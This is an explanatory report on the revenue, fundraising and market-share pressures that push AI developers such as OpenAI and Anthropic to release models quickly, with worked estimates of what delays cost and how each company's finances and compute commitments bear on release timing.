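# Revenue, fundraising and market-share pressures that push AI developers to release quickly

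## How frontier models reach the public and how their developers are paid

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable of their time. The best known in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Their main AI products are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and can write, answer questions, produce software and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Several times a year, each company has a new model nearly ready and must decide when to release it.

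Releasing a model early brings in money and attention sooner, but leaves less time for testing and for the company's own use of the model. Some people inside the industry think commercial pressure pushes developers to release sooner. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a commercial race to the bottom "is very real", although he also thinks competition can spread good practice from one company to the next. The strength of this pressure depends on what happens between training and release, and on where the money comes from.

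### From training to general release

Development starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection while thousands of chips run for weeks or months. The resulting model is knowledgeable but awkward to use. The developer then trains it further by rewarding good answers and giving it practice at tasks such as programming, where a computer can check the result. This stage also includes work on alignment, which means getting the model to behave as its developer intends. Staff then begin to use the model in their own work (internal use), and safety testers look for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. Next, a few selected outsiders get access. At general release, any paying customer, or the public, can use the model. These stages overlap a good deal, and testing runs alongside most of the others.

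A developer can add or save time at any stage, even before training starts. In late 2026 Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its alignment and to protect its weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

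Internal use can reveal problems that formal tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company trained a model for long-running tasks and gave a limited group of staff access to it. The staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures. If the company had gone straight from its tests to general release, customers would presumably have encountered the failures first.

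Developers also use new models to do AI research, and delaying that use has a different effect. Anthropic says that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using any model that advances the frontier in research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports estimates by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's model, the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime. The 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid AI progress. The model is speculative, but its estimates show that a delay's effect depends on the stage at which it occurs as well as its length.

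Executives decide when testing is complete. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards for a new model, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the result. The executives responsible for revenue therefore also judge, with board oversight, whether a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI tightened its controls in August 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* put the resulting increase in compute (chips and running time) during development at 20% and predicted longer release cycles.

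The last two stages can turn one model into two products. In mid-2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic (2026) describes in its system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, as two configurations of the same model. Mythos 5 went first to selected partners. Fable 5 went to the general public, with extra filters to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to train a rival model on its answers. When a filter triggers, an older model answers instead, which happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* quotes the company as saying that it had spent "the past few months" improving these safeguards until they were robust enough for general release. Anthropic also cited more than 1,000 hours of testing in which nobody found a universal way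 around them. A thousand hours is about one working week for 25 people, so most of the calendar time probably went into building the safeguards. Adding testers can shorten the testing of a finished filter, but it is much less clear that adding staff can shorten the time needed to build a good one.

### Announcing, demonstrating, releasing and publishing weights

News reports use "launch" for four acts with different consequences. In an announcement, the developer says only that a model exists or is coming. A demonstration shows what the model can do, for example through a test score or a solved problem, but doesn't let outsiders use it. A release lets outsiders use the model, normally over the internet and on machines the developer controls, so the developer can charge for it, monitor it, change it or withdraw it. Fable 5's filters work only because of that control. Publishing the weights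 (hence "open-weight" models) gives outsiders the model itself. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run and alter it, and the developer cannot take it back.

Anthropic used one web page to announce Mythos 5 and Fable 5, release Fable 5 to the public, and demonstrate Mythos 5, which most readers could not use. It reported that Mythos 5, with only high-level human input, had trained a scientific model that outperformed one recently published in the journal *Science* and was a hundredth of its size. Meta, by contrast, released a closed model, Muse Wonder, in October 2026 and published the weights of a different model, Muse Spark Open, three days later. Muse Spark Open is small enough to run on two desktop computers. Patience (2026) observes in *Edition 15* of a newsletter on the AI industry that Meta makes no money directly from either model.

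A demonstration may satisfy investors and prospective recruits while the model stays in-house, but customers pay only for something they can use. A company under pressure only from investors can therefore relieve that pressure without a general release, which matters for any claim about why it hurried.

### Where the money comes from and where it goes

Developers sell access in two main ways. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee for a product such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which has 1.2 billion weekly users, including those who don't pay, according to *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026). Businesses and programmers more often pay by the token, a fragment of text that is usually a little shorter than a word. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists Fable 5's price as $10 per million tokens the customer sends and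 $50 per million the model writes. At those prices, a request with a 20,000-token document and a 2,000-token answer costs 20 cents for the document and 10 cents for the answer. Per-token charges brought in about $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.28 billion revenue in the first half of 2026, according to the company's stock market filing, as reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

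Google and Meta have long earned money from advertising, and OpenAI began doing so more recently. The remaining source of income is cloud sales. Companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing power, and they can sell their existing business customers access to AI models, either their own or other companies'. Meta has no such cloud business, which is partly why Patience doubts that it can sell Muse Wonder.

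AI developers spend most of their money on compute. Epoch AI, a research institute, divides Anthropic's 2025 spending of roughly $9.7 billion into $4.1 billion for research compute (training runs and experiments), $2.7 billion for compute to serve customers, and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. Epoch AI calls these figures somewhat speculative because they rest on press reports. Figures for two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, are more reliable because both companies had to publish their accounts before listing in January 2026. MiniMax spent about 45% of its total on research compute and 12% on compute to serve customers, while Z.ai spent 59% and 3%.

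In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, or about 15 cents for each dollar of revenue, down from 60 cents in Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. Kahn adds $9.7 billion for research and development and describes all of it as computing and infrastructure. But Sacra, a firm that analyses technology companies, puts Anthropic's entire compute bill for those six months at about $8.9 billion. If Sacra is correct, the $9.7 billion must include other research costs, such as salaries. Either way, a developer has already paid for training by the time a model is ready, and selling the finished model costs comparatively little.

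### Run-rate revenue

Most published revenue figures for these companies are run-rates, also called annualized revenue, which scale recent sales up to a full year. The recent period may be a quarter, a month or a single day, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. Anthropic multiplies its usage sales from the last 28 days by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription revenue, according to a report by Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, quoted by Willison (2026).

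Suppose a developer sells $100 million of usage a day and collects $500 million a month from subscribers:

- Usage: 28 × $100 million = $2.8 billion, and 13 × $2.8 billion = $36.4 billion.
- Subscriptions: 12 × $500 million = $6 billion.
- Run-rate revenue: $42.4 billion.

The 28-day window removes a small distortion caused by differences in month length. If a developer instead multiplied each calendar month's usage by 12, the same daily pace would give $33.6 billion after a 28-day February and $37.2 billion after March.

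A larger problem is that a run-rate is a pace rather than a year's actual sales, and for a fast-growing company it depends heavily on the period chosen. Doubling Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 gives about $32.6 billion a year. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion, and multiplying that by four gives $46.4 billion.

Comparisons between companies are even rougher. OpenAI ended November 2026 at a run-rate of about $50 billion, or about $4.2 billion a month. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company combines its subscription income with a yearly projection of usage, but OpenAI declined to explain its method to Forlini. Many outlets had earlier put the figure at $70 billion. Quarterly accounts are better evidence when a company publishes them.

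### The main developers

| Developer | Owner | Main source of money | Newest models, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private investors; stock market listing planned for 2027 | Subscriptions and business use, with some advertising | GPT-6.2 |
| Anthropic | Public shareholders since November 2026; co-founders control just over half of the general vote | Usage charges to businesses | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 |
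| Google | Alphabet, a listed company | Advertising and cloud services | Gemini 4 Neon |
| Meta | Public shareholders; a listed company | Advertising | Muse Wonder (closed) and Muse Spark Open (open weights) |

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its listing, describes a special share that gives the co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters. It also describes a trust that has no financial stake and can choose most of the board. The law requires the company to balance profit against a stated public benefit. Outside shareholders therefore have little formal power over a release date, though they can still sell their shares. Other large companies train models too, including Amazon, which released its first open model, Ergo, in December 2026.

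### Five pressures, and a way to tell them apart

Five pressures push developers to release models early. A model brings in no revenue from customers until they can use it. Current and prospective investors look for signs that a company is growing and near the front. Recruits want to work where the best models are, and they judge partly by what a company has shown. Customers can often cut their spending or leave at short notice, so a developer whose models fall behind may lose them. Rivals may also launch first and take sales and attention from a company that waits.

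Developers still have reasons to delay a release. Waiting gives them time to find and fix dangerous behaviour, and it prevents competitors from training their own models on the new model's answers. It also keeps scarce compute, and the model itself, free for the developer's own research. That matters a lot if Mowshowitz (2026) is right, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that Anthropic's core business plan is to use its models to build better ones.

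Several pressures usually act on a company at once, so a fast release does not by itself show which of them mattered. A pressure mattered if the company would have released the model later without it. Nobody can rerun the decision, so the useful evidence comes from cases in which a pressure was weak or missing and the company's behaviour is on record. Meta is a partial example. It earns nothing directly from Muse Wonder or Muse Spark Open and released both within three days, so immediate income from selling the models cannot explain the timing. The hope of later income might explain it, as might any of the other four pressures.

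## What a week of delay costs in revenue

Customers pay most for a model while it is better than the alternatives. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had been the main staff author of the US government's AI Action Plan, used this fact to argue against delay in a June 2026 essay quoted by Willison (2026). He wrote that developers train frontier models at enormous cost and recover a significant fraction of it in the few months after release, before rivals catch up and profit margins shrink. Each week of delay therefore cuts into what he called "the narrow window that labs have to make their accounting work".

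Ball was objecting to government-imposed delays. Two weeks earlier, a US government order had forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5. Officials had also just asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. The Information reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the model would therefore go only to a small group of partners at first.

Ball had a stake in the matter too, because he was about to join OpenAI, whose newest model fell under the policy he was criticising. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* had reported his hiring as head of strategic futures about a week before Willison quoted the essay. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, an interview from the same month, he said he would keep an independent public voice.

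### Training costs and the release date

Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimate in *Can AI companies become profitable?* that OpenAI spent about $15 billion on research and development in 2025. It spent about $5 billion of that in the four months before it released GPT-5 in August.

Once a model is finished, the money spent developing it is a sunk cost, so only future income should affect the release date. If two finished models can each earn $1 billion over the next six months, a week's delay costs both developers the same amount, even if one model cost $500 million to develop and the other cost $5 billion.

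Training costs can still matter indirectly. A company that is short of cash may need revenue from the new model soon to pay its bills. A company deciding whether to train its next model will also take expected delays into account, because it has not yet spent the money for that training. If a government holds up every release by two months, each future training run becomes a worse investment.

Ball made a similar point when he wrote that nobody is building $100 billion data centres to serve whichever 100 companies the government approves. He probably had in mind the roughly 100 American companies and agencies that had regained access to Anthropic's models by late June (Evans, 2026). His argument therefore works better as a case against routine government delays than as an explanation of why a company releases a finished model this month instead of next month.

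### How much GPT-5 earned

Sevilla and colleagues also provide the best available test of the claim that developers recover much of their spending soon after release. They looked at the 127 days in late 2025 when GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model. Over that period:

- OpenAI took in about $6 billion from all its products.
- It spent about $4 billion on compute to serve customers, including people who paid nothing.
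- That left a gross profit of about $2 billion, before salaries, marketing and other running costs.

The $2 billion is 40% of what OpenAI spent on research and development in the four months before launch. Ball's "significant fraction" is a fair description, although GPT-5 did not pay for itself while it was the main model. In the paper's accounting, OpenAI roughly broke even on running its products after salaries, marketing and administration, with nothing left to pay for research.

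But these figures cover everything OpenAI sold, including older models, so much of the money would have come in without GPT-5. OpenAI's revenue first passed $1 billion a month in July 2025, just before the launch. If sales had stayed at that level, the company would have taken in about $4.2 billion over the 127 days. The remaining $1.8 billion or so works out to about $100 million a week.

Even that estimate probably credits GPT-5 with too much, since OpenAI's sales were already growing quickly. But sales might have fallen if OpenAI had kept offering an older model while its rivals improved. The estimate is rough, but it is less than a third of the $330 million OpenAI was taking in each week, so dividing total revenue by the number of weeks greatly overstates the cost of a week's delay.

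### Lost revenue and postponed revenue

The earning window is the period after release when a model is good enough relative to its rivals that its developer can charge a high price. The cost of a delay depends mainly on whether it pushes back the end of this window as well as the start.

In a hypothetical case, a developer has a finished model that would lead the market and earn $100 million a week after the cost of serving customers. Its old model earns $30 million a week. A rival will launch an equally good model in week 12, ending the new model's advantage.

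If the developer waits four weeks, it earns $30 million a week during the wait instead of $100 million. The rival still arrives in week 12, so the developer can't make up the lost revenue later. It loses 4 × $70 million = $280 million.

If the rival also slips by four weeks, the developer still gets its 12 weeks in the lead and earns the same extra $840 million (12 × $70 million), but four weeks later. At a discount rate of 20% a year, that delay costs about $13 million ($840 million × 20% × 4/52), less than a twentieth of the $280 million lost in the first case. If the rival slips by only two weeks, the developer loses about half of the $280 million.

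Ball assumes that a delay doesn't move the end of the window. That is reasonable when one company delays alone and its rivals don't change their plans in response, but less so when a government holds up several companies together, as the US government did in June 2026. Anthropic could not sell Fable 5 for most of that month, but OpenAI could not sell GPT-5.6 freely either, so part of the revenue each company lost was only postponed.

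The end of the window would still have moved back less than the start, for two reasons. First, Chinese developers were outside the government's reach, although Mowshowitz, in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, put them roughly nine months behind and thought the seven-month lead left after a two-month delay would be enough. Second, he pointed out that a review slows releases without slowing development. A company's next model can therefore arrive on schedule and replace the delayed one sooner after its release.

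The cost of delay also depends on the developer's supply of chips. In the example, the old model earns much less than the new one. But a developer with more customers than it can serve may already earn a lot from its old model, and serving the new model then takes chips away from the old one. If the old model would earn $80 million a week on the same chips, $20 million less than the new one, four weeks of delay costs 4 × $20 million = $80 million.

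Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The company blamed the loss mainly on extra compute it had to buy under short-term deals, which costs much more than compute under its long-term contracts. When a company has to buy compute this way, extra sales are worth less than the revenue figures suggest.

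Waiting can also improve the product. In the original example, a four-week delay leaves eight weeks before the rival arrives. To recover $280 million in that time, the improved model would need to earn an extra $35 million a week, bringing weekly revenue to $135 million. That is a lot to expect from a month's work on a model that is already good, but it may be realistic if the work fixes an obvious fault that would put customers off.

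Mowshowitz calls the first few weeks of a government review "mostly 'free'" because other preparations need that time anyway, and he adds that many releases feel rushed. Ball's claim about every week of delay is therefore too strong for the first few weeks, but it becomes more plausible once the model, its safeguards and the servers are all ready.

### How long a lead lasts

OpenAI replaced GPT-5 as its main model after about four months, and Sevilla and colleagues think Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three. The company Artificial Analysis runs a large set of tests on new models and combines the results into an index. *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* (Tunguz, 2026) tracked the best available score on this index from November 2025 and found that it rose by three points or more about once every three and a half months, with smaller rises in between.

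That is not quite the length of one company's lead, because the same company may produce two rises in a row. A small rise by a rival may also be enough to draw customers away. Fable 5's lead was shorter on some measures. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public soon after Fable 5 returned in July, and Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch* reports that OpenAI listed several tests on which the top version of GPT-5.6 beat Fable 5. OpenAI chose which tests to list, so this does not prove that GPT-5.6 was better overall.

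If a typical window lasts between 12 and 18 weeks, one week's delay removes about 6% to 8% of it.

### What happens to prices when rivals catch up

In July 2026, Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese developer Moonshot released new models within eight days of one another. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* called this the start of a price war. SpaceX's Grok 4.5 was competitive with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on programming tests and cost less than half as much. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 matched Opus 4.8 on some tests for a fraction of the price. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of its model, Kimi K3, though the model's size makes it expensive to run.

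The three companies released cheap new models rather than cutting the prices of existing ones. These models competed with Opus 4.8 rather than with Fable 5, which cost twice as much. This fits Ball's account fairly well, since the pressure fell first on models just below the top.

Open-weight models do not always undercut the leaders by much. Tunguz (2026) compared prices that month and found that the median open-weight model near the frontier was only about 15% cheaper than OpenAI's older GPT-5.2. The cheapest, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was about 90% cheaper.

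Nolan reports from Anthropic's accounts that lower prices on new model versions and discounts in customers' contracts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, though total revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. Some of the price cuts came with Anthropic's own releases, so a new model does not always let its developer charge more.

A company that keeps replacing its models can raise its overall profit margin even while each model becomes less profitable with age. Anthropic kept replacing its models, and the share of revenue it spent on serving customers fell sharply between 2025 and 2026. So Ball may be right about individual models even though developers' overall margins have improved.

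### How much older models keep earning

The cost of delay in the hypothetical example depends heavily on the assumption that the old model earns $30 million a week. If older models earn more than that, waiting costs less. Usage data suggest that most work does not go to the newest and best models.

Tunguz, a venture investor, studied OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. For each of 30 weeks from November 2025 to May 2026, he matched the most-used models with their scores from Artificial Analysis. He counted a model as near the frontier if it scored within 10% of that week's best. About 84% of the tokens went to models below that level. The near-frontier share fell from 17.5% in the first 13 weeks to 14.6% in the last 13.

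The data leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, who may well prefer the best models. Token counts are also a poor measure of revenue. In one week of August, the six models that handled most of the traffic cost about $0.50 per million tokens on average, compared with $20 for Fable 5. If the 16% of tokens from models near the frontier had all sold at Fable 5's price and the rest at $0.50, that 16% would have brought in about 88% of the revenue.

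Tunguz cites spending data from Ramp, which handles payments for American businesses. A month after launch, Fable 5 accounted for 6% of the tokens that Ramp's customers bought from Anthropic and 11% of what they spent with it. OpenAI's customers switched faster, with the top version of GPT-5.6 accounting for about a quarter of their tokens.

Tunguz expects each new leading model to win over fewer customers than the one before, because businesses tend to keep using a model that already does a task well. He says many of the start-ups he invests in now choose smaller, cheaper models, though his impression may not apply to large companies. If he is right, a week of delay will cost any developer with a strong older model less revenue over time.

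### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June it received a government directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to switch off both models for every customer to comply. Its other models stayed available. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

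Anthropic thus lost about 19 days of sales of its best widely available model. Ramp's figures allow a rough estimate of the cost. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5* gives the company's run-rate revenue in May as more than $47 billion, or about $900 million a week. Assuming Fable 5 would have brought in 11% of that revenue from the start, and that customers bought nothing else in its place, the withdrawal would have cost about $270 million, a little over 2% of Anthropic's revenue for the quarter.

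Anthropic probably lost less revenue than this over those 19 days. Subscribers could use Fable 5 at no extra charge until 22 June, so for about half the period Anthropic would have earned little more from them. A new model also takes time to reach 11% of spending, and customers could go back to Opus while they waited. However, the estimate leaves out any customers who moved to a rival and stayed there.

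*How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, reached a similar view by a different method. Its median forecast of Anthropic's run-rate revenue in May 2027 was $93 billion both before and after the withdrawal. FutureSearch reasoned that Anthropic's fastest-growing product, the programming tool Claude Code, ran on models that the order did not affect. Because this is a forecast, it cannot show what customers actually did.

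Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed soon after the withdrawal, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. But nearly all of the withdrawal fell in the second quarter, and Fable 5 was on sale throughout the third. *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)* (Blodget, 2026) estimates that revenue barely grew between July and September. Sales lost in June cannot directly explain this, but the withdrawal could have had a delayed effect, for instance by making large customers reluctant to depend on Fable 5.

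The slowdown has several other possible causes. Mowshowitz mentions that users disliked several versions of Opus, that OpenAI had an impressive rival model, and that customers may use AI less in the summer. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) reports that spending by the heaviest users among more than 85,000 American businesses peaked in July. A company that more than doubles its sales in one quarter will also struggle to do so again in the next. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third, so its growth slowed much less in dollars than in percentage terms.

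Mowshowitz also names the customer-data rules that came with Fable 5. Anthropic required itself to keep customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. It said in its June statement that this "carries real costs for us with customers". A safety measure can therefore reduce sales without delaying a release, and a company that looked only at the release date would miss those lost sales.

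### GPT-6.2 and the value of a release

Releasing a model does not reliably bring in more money. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026, but Forlini reports that its revenue run-rate at the end of that month was about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal target. Landymore adds that revenue had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters, so growth stopped abruptly.

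People familiar with OpenAI's finances at least partly blamed GPT-6.2 itself. Several early testers had criticised the model in public. One was impressed by its ability to operate a computer but "genuinely hated" parts of it and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for programming. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which came out the same month, was also gaining users.

The dates make it hard to blame GPT-6.2 for the whole shortfall. *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that consumers and businesses had already spent less than OpenAI expected in October, before the model was out. Demand may have been weakening across the industry, as Ramp's figures for heavy users suggest. Or customers may have been holding back until OpenAI had something better to offer, which would support Ball's view that waiting is expensive. The figures are run-rates from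 anonymous sources and cover only the first few weeks after GPT-6.2's release.

Still, the shortfall was large. If $50 billion was 20% below target, the target was about $62.5 billion, and the gap was around $240 million a week. Ball's argument assumes that a model starts to earn its premium on release, but that happens only if customers prefer the model. If they don't, the company loses little by spending another month on improvements, provided a month is enough to fix what they dislike.

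## Paying for computing power: commitments, cash and the need for income now

If a developer has large bills coming due and might run out of money before it can raise more, a dollar this quarter can be worth considerably more to it than a dollar next year. In the earlier example, receiving the same $840 million four weeks late cost the developer only about $13 million, but that figure counts only interest and assumes the company can afford to wait.

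### Fixed bills and uncertain sales

Developers agree to buy most of their compute long before they know how much they will sell. At a conference in December 2025, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic may lose customers to competitors if it arranges too little capacity, and that its revenue may not cover the cost if it arranges too much, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). He said the company plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which means it sees about a one-in-ten chance of slower growth.

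A compute commitment is a contract to pay for computing power in future years, however much the developer earns. Most businesses buy fewer supplies when they sell less, but a developer with these contracts cannot cut its costs much.

Suppose a developer expects $60 billion of sales and $66 billion of costs, nearly all of them fixed, so it plans to burn $6 billion of cash. If sales come in 10% low, at $54 billion, it burns $12 billion instead, doubling the amount it must find from savings, investors or lenders.

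Many of Anthropic's customers can leave at short notice, while Anthropic has far less freedom to leave its own contracts. Kahn reports that the company has been offering large customers lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend that they can't cancel. In June 2026, it had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver. Its purchase and lease contracts require it to pay $70.7 billion, more than six times as much, in the 12 months from October 2026.

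Fixed contracts also raise the cost of delaying a finished model. If a model would bring in $100 million a week and need $30 million of extra compute, a week's delay normally costs $70 million, because the developer saves the money it would have spent on compute. If the developer has already committed to pay for enough chips and they would otherwise sit idle, the delay costs the full $100 million. In practice, a frontier developer usually has experiments waiting to run, so the chips would still be of some use.

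### The value of early cash

The value of early cash is what a dollar is worth to a company, beyond ordinary interest, because it arrives before the next financing instead of after it. It depends on two quantities: the probability *p* that the company will run short before that financing, and the extra cost *c* of each dollar it is short. A company in trouble might have to sell shares cheaply, borrow at a high rate or cancel a training run. As a rough approximation:

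value of early cash per dollar = *p* × *c*

If the company has a 20% chance of running short, and each missing dollar would cost it an extra $1.50, early cash is worth 30 cents more per dollar.

In the earlier case, a four-week delay postpones 12 weeks of extra revenue, at $70 million a week, without losing any of it. If the company's next financing is due in week 10, the delay moves $280 million of that revenue (4 × $70 million) from before the financing to after it. At 30 cents per dollar moved, that costs the company $84 million, in addition to the $13 million of interest.

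If the company is certain to have enough cash, *p* is zero and the extra cost disappears. It also disappears if the financing comes long after the model's lead has ended, because the money arrives in time either way. A large compute bill therefore makes speed more valuable only if the company might be unable to pay it.

### OpenAI's spending and cash

OpenAI took in $13 billion in 2025, beating its target of $10 billion, and spent $34 billion, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). It spent about $19 billion on research and development, more than the $15 billion that Sevilla and colleagues estimated, and nearly $6 billion on sales and marketing.

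The company's revenue has since grown to a pace of about $50 billion a year, but its spending has grown too. It now expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to *OpenAI Has a New North Star, and It's Not More Users* (Yildirim, 2026).

OpenAI has had trouble raising money to cover this. It first sought $30 billion in its latest round and had raised less than half of that by early November, according to Tangermann (2026), in *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall*. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, reports that investors wired $11 billion on 6 November and might add up to $9 billion. In early December the company was still struggling to complete the reduced $20 billion round. At the 2026 rate of spending:

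- Cash burn: $45 billion ÷ 12 = $3.75 billion a month.
- The $11 billion received covers 2.9 months.
- The full $20 billion would cover 5.3 months.

OpenAI also had whatever remained from earlier rounds, including a $122 billion round in March 2026, so these figures do not mean that it was three months from running out of money. If investors had paid the full $122 billion in cash, OpenAI would have at least $77 billion of it left after a full year's burn. The new $11 billion would bring that to at least $88 billion, enough for more than two years at the rate forecast for 2027.

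Investors often pay for very large funding rounds in instalments, sometimes with conditions attached, so OpenAI could have much less cash in the bank than the announced totals. The company is private and does not publish its cash balance, so it is hard to estimate how much getting cash sooner is worth to it.

OpenAI also has more than $665 billion of commitments for chips and data centres, according to a July report that Deutscher cites. By May, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, was reportedly worried that the company had commitments on this scale while missing revenue targets, and she privately suggested waiting until 2027 to list its shares.

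The November shortfall shows why she might worry. Revenue was running about $12.5 billion a year below target. If the forecast of a $40 billion cash burn in 2027 assumed that OpenAI would meet the target, and its costs are fixed, the same gap throughout that year would raise the burn to $52.5 billion. The forecast may already allow for some of the shortfall, because both were reported in the same week.

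### Brockman's memo on revenue

On 3 December 2026, the day The Wall Street Journal reported the shortfall, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo that the company's main measure of success would now be "time-discounted revenue" instead of the number of people using its products. He argued that user numbers need "a second step to turn into revenue". Bloomberg obtained the memo, and several other outlets described it.

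He wanted staff to consider a project's direct effect on revenue before starting it, and most projects to aim for results in about six months. Two years "is an eternity in AI", he wrote. He also wanted OpenAI to use compute more efficiently so that more of it could go towards earning revenue.

Time-discounted revenue is the present value of expected future sales, so later sales count for less. Yildirim points out that it is not a generally accepted measure. Reports of the memo do not give a discount rate. At an assumed rate of 20% a year, $100 million of revenue is worth about $91 million today if it arrives in six months and about $69 million if it arrives in two years. A two-year project would therefore have to bring in about $131 million to match a six-month project that brings in $100 million. At a rate of 50%, it would need about $184 million.

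Brockman made some exceptions. OpenAI will keep making long-term investments, such as using AI to develop drugs, and will invest most consistently in keeping its general reasoning models at the frontier, according to *OpenAI筹备IPO*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a fuller English text, in which Brockman calls these models "the most important foundation of two-year revenue". He also told staff to accept the pressures of running a disciplined business but resist any that get in the way of OpenAI's mission.

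The new measure gives OpenAI little extra reason to release a finished model a few weeks sooner. Even at a 50% discount rate, receiving the same revenue four weeks late lowers its present value by only about 3%. Delay costs much more if a rival would take the sales in the meantime, but that is true under any measure of revenue.

The memo probably has more effect on what staff choose to work on. A project that might prevent harm but brings in no sales could become harder to justify, although safety work that makes a product easier to sell would still count in that product's favour. The measure also counts revenue, not profit, so a $100 sale that costs $90 to serve counts the same as one that costs $10, even though the second reduces cash burn far more. Brockman's point about using compute efficiently only partly corrects for this.

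*When the growth story becomes a revenue story (OpenAI)* (Neely, 2026) quotes him telling staff that OpenAI will now sometimes build for people and companies that can pay before it can offer a capability to everyone. The free and cheap versions of its products will stay. This could let OpenAI start earning from a model before it has enough compute to serve its 1.2 billion weekly users, most of whom pay nothing.

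Yildirim concludes that safety is not OpenAI's main priority in the months before its listing. She contrasts the memo with a September interview in which Sam Altman said OpenAI was staying private for now so it could make decisions that were not obviously good for its business or shareholders. Her conclusion goes further than the published quotations, which do not mention release dates, the length of testing or what staff should do when a safety concern conflicts with a revenue target. The memo is good evidence that OpenAI's leaders wanted revenue sooner, but it does not show that they shortened testing for any model.

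### Anthropic's cash and its reported losses

Anthropic has signed even larger contracts than OpenAI, but it has plenty of cash. At the end of June 2026 it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, as Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports from its stock market filing. That was equal to most of the $141.1 billion it had raised since it was founded. Its operations generated a net $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of the year, after using a net $1.5 billion a year earlier.

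In the same filing, Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for those six months. About $72.4 billion of this came from a change in the value of convertible notes and similar investments. A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares. If an investor lends $1 billion and the shares it could receive become worth $3 billion, the company may have to record a $2 billion loss without paying out any cash. Much of Anthropic's reported loss therefore came from the rise in its own valuation. Mowshowitz adds that the notes had in effect already become shares.

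Similar accounting added another $8.8 billion in expenses. Anthropic's operating loss, which excludes these items, was only $693 million. In the third quarter it reported a net loss of $23.3 billion, again mostly from non-cash charges, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026).

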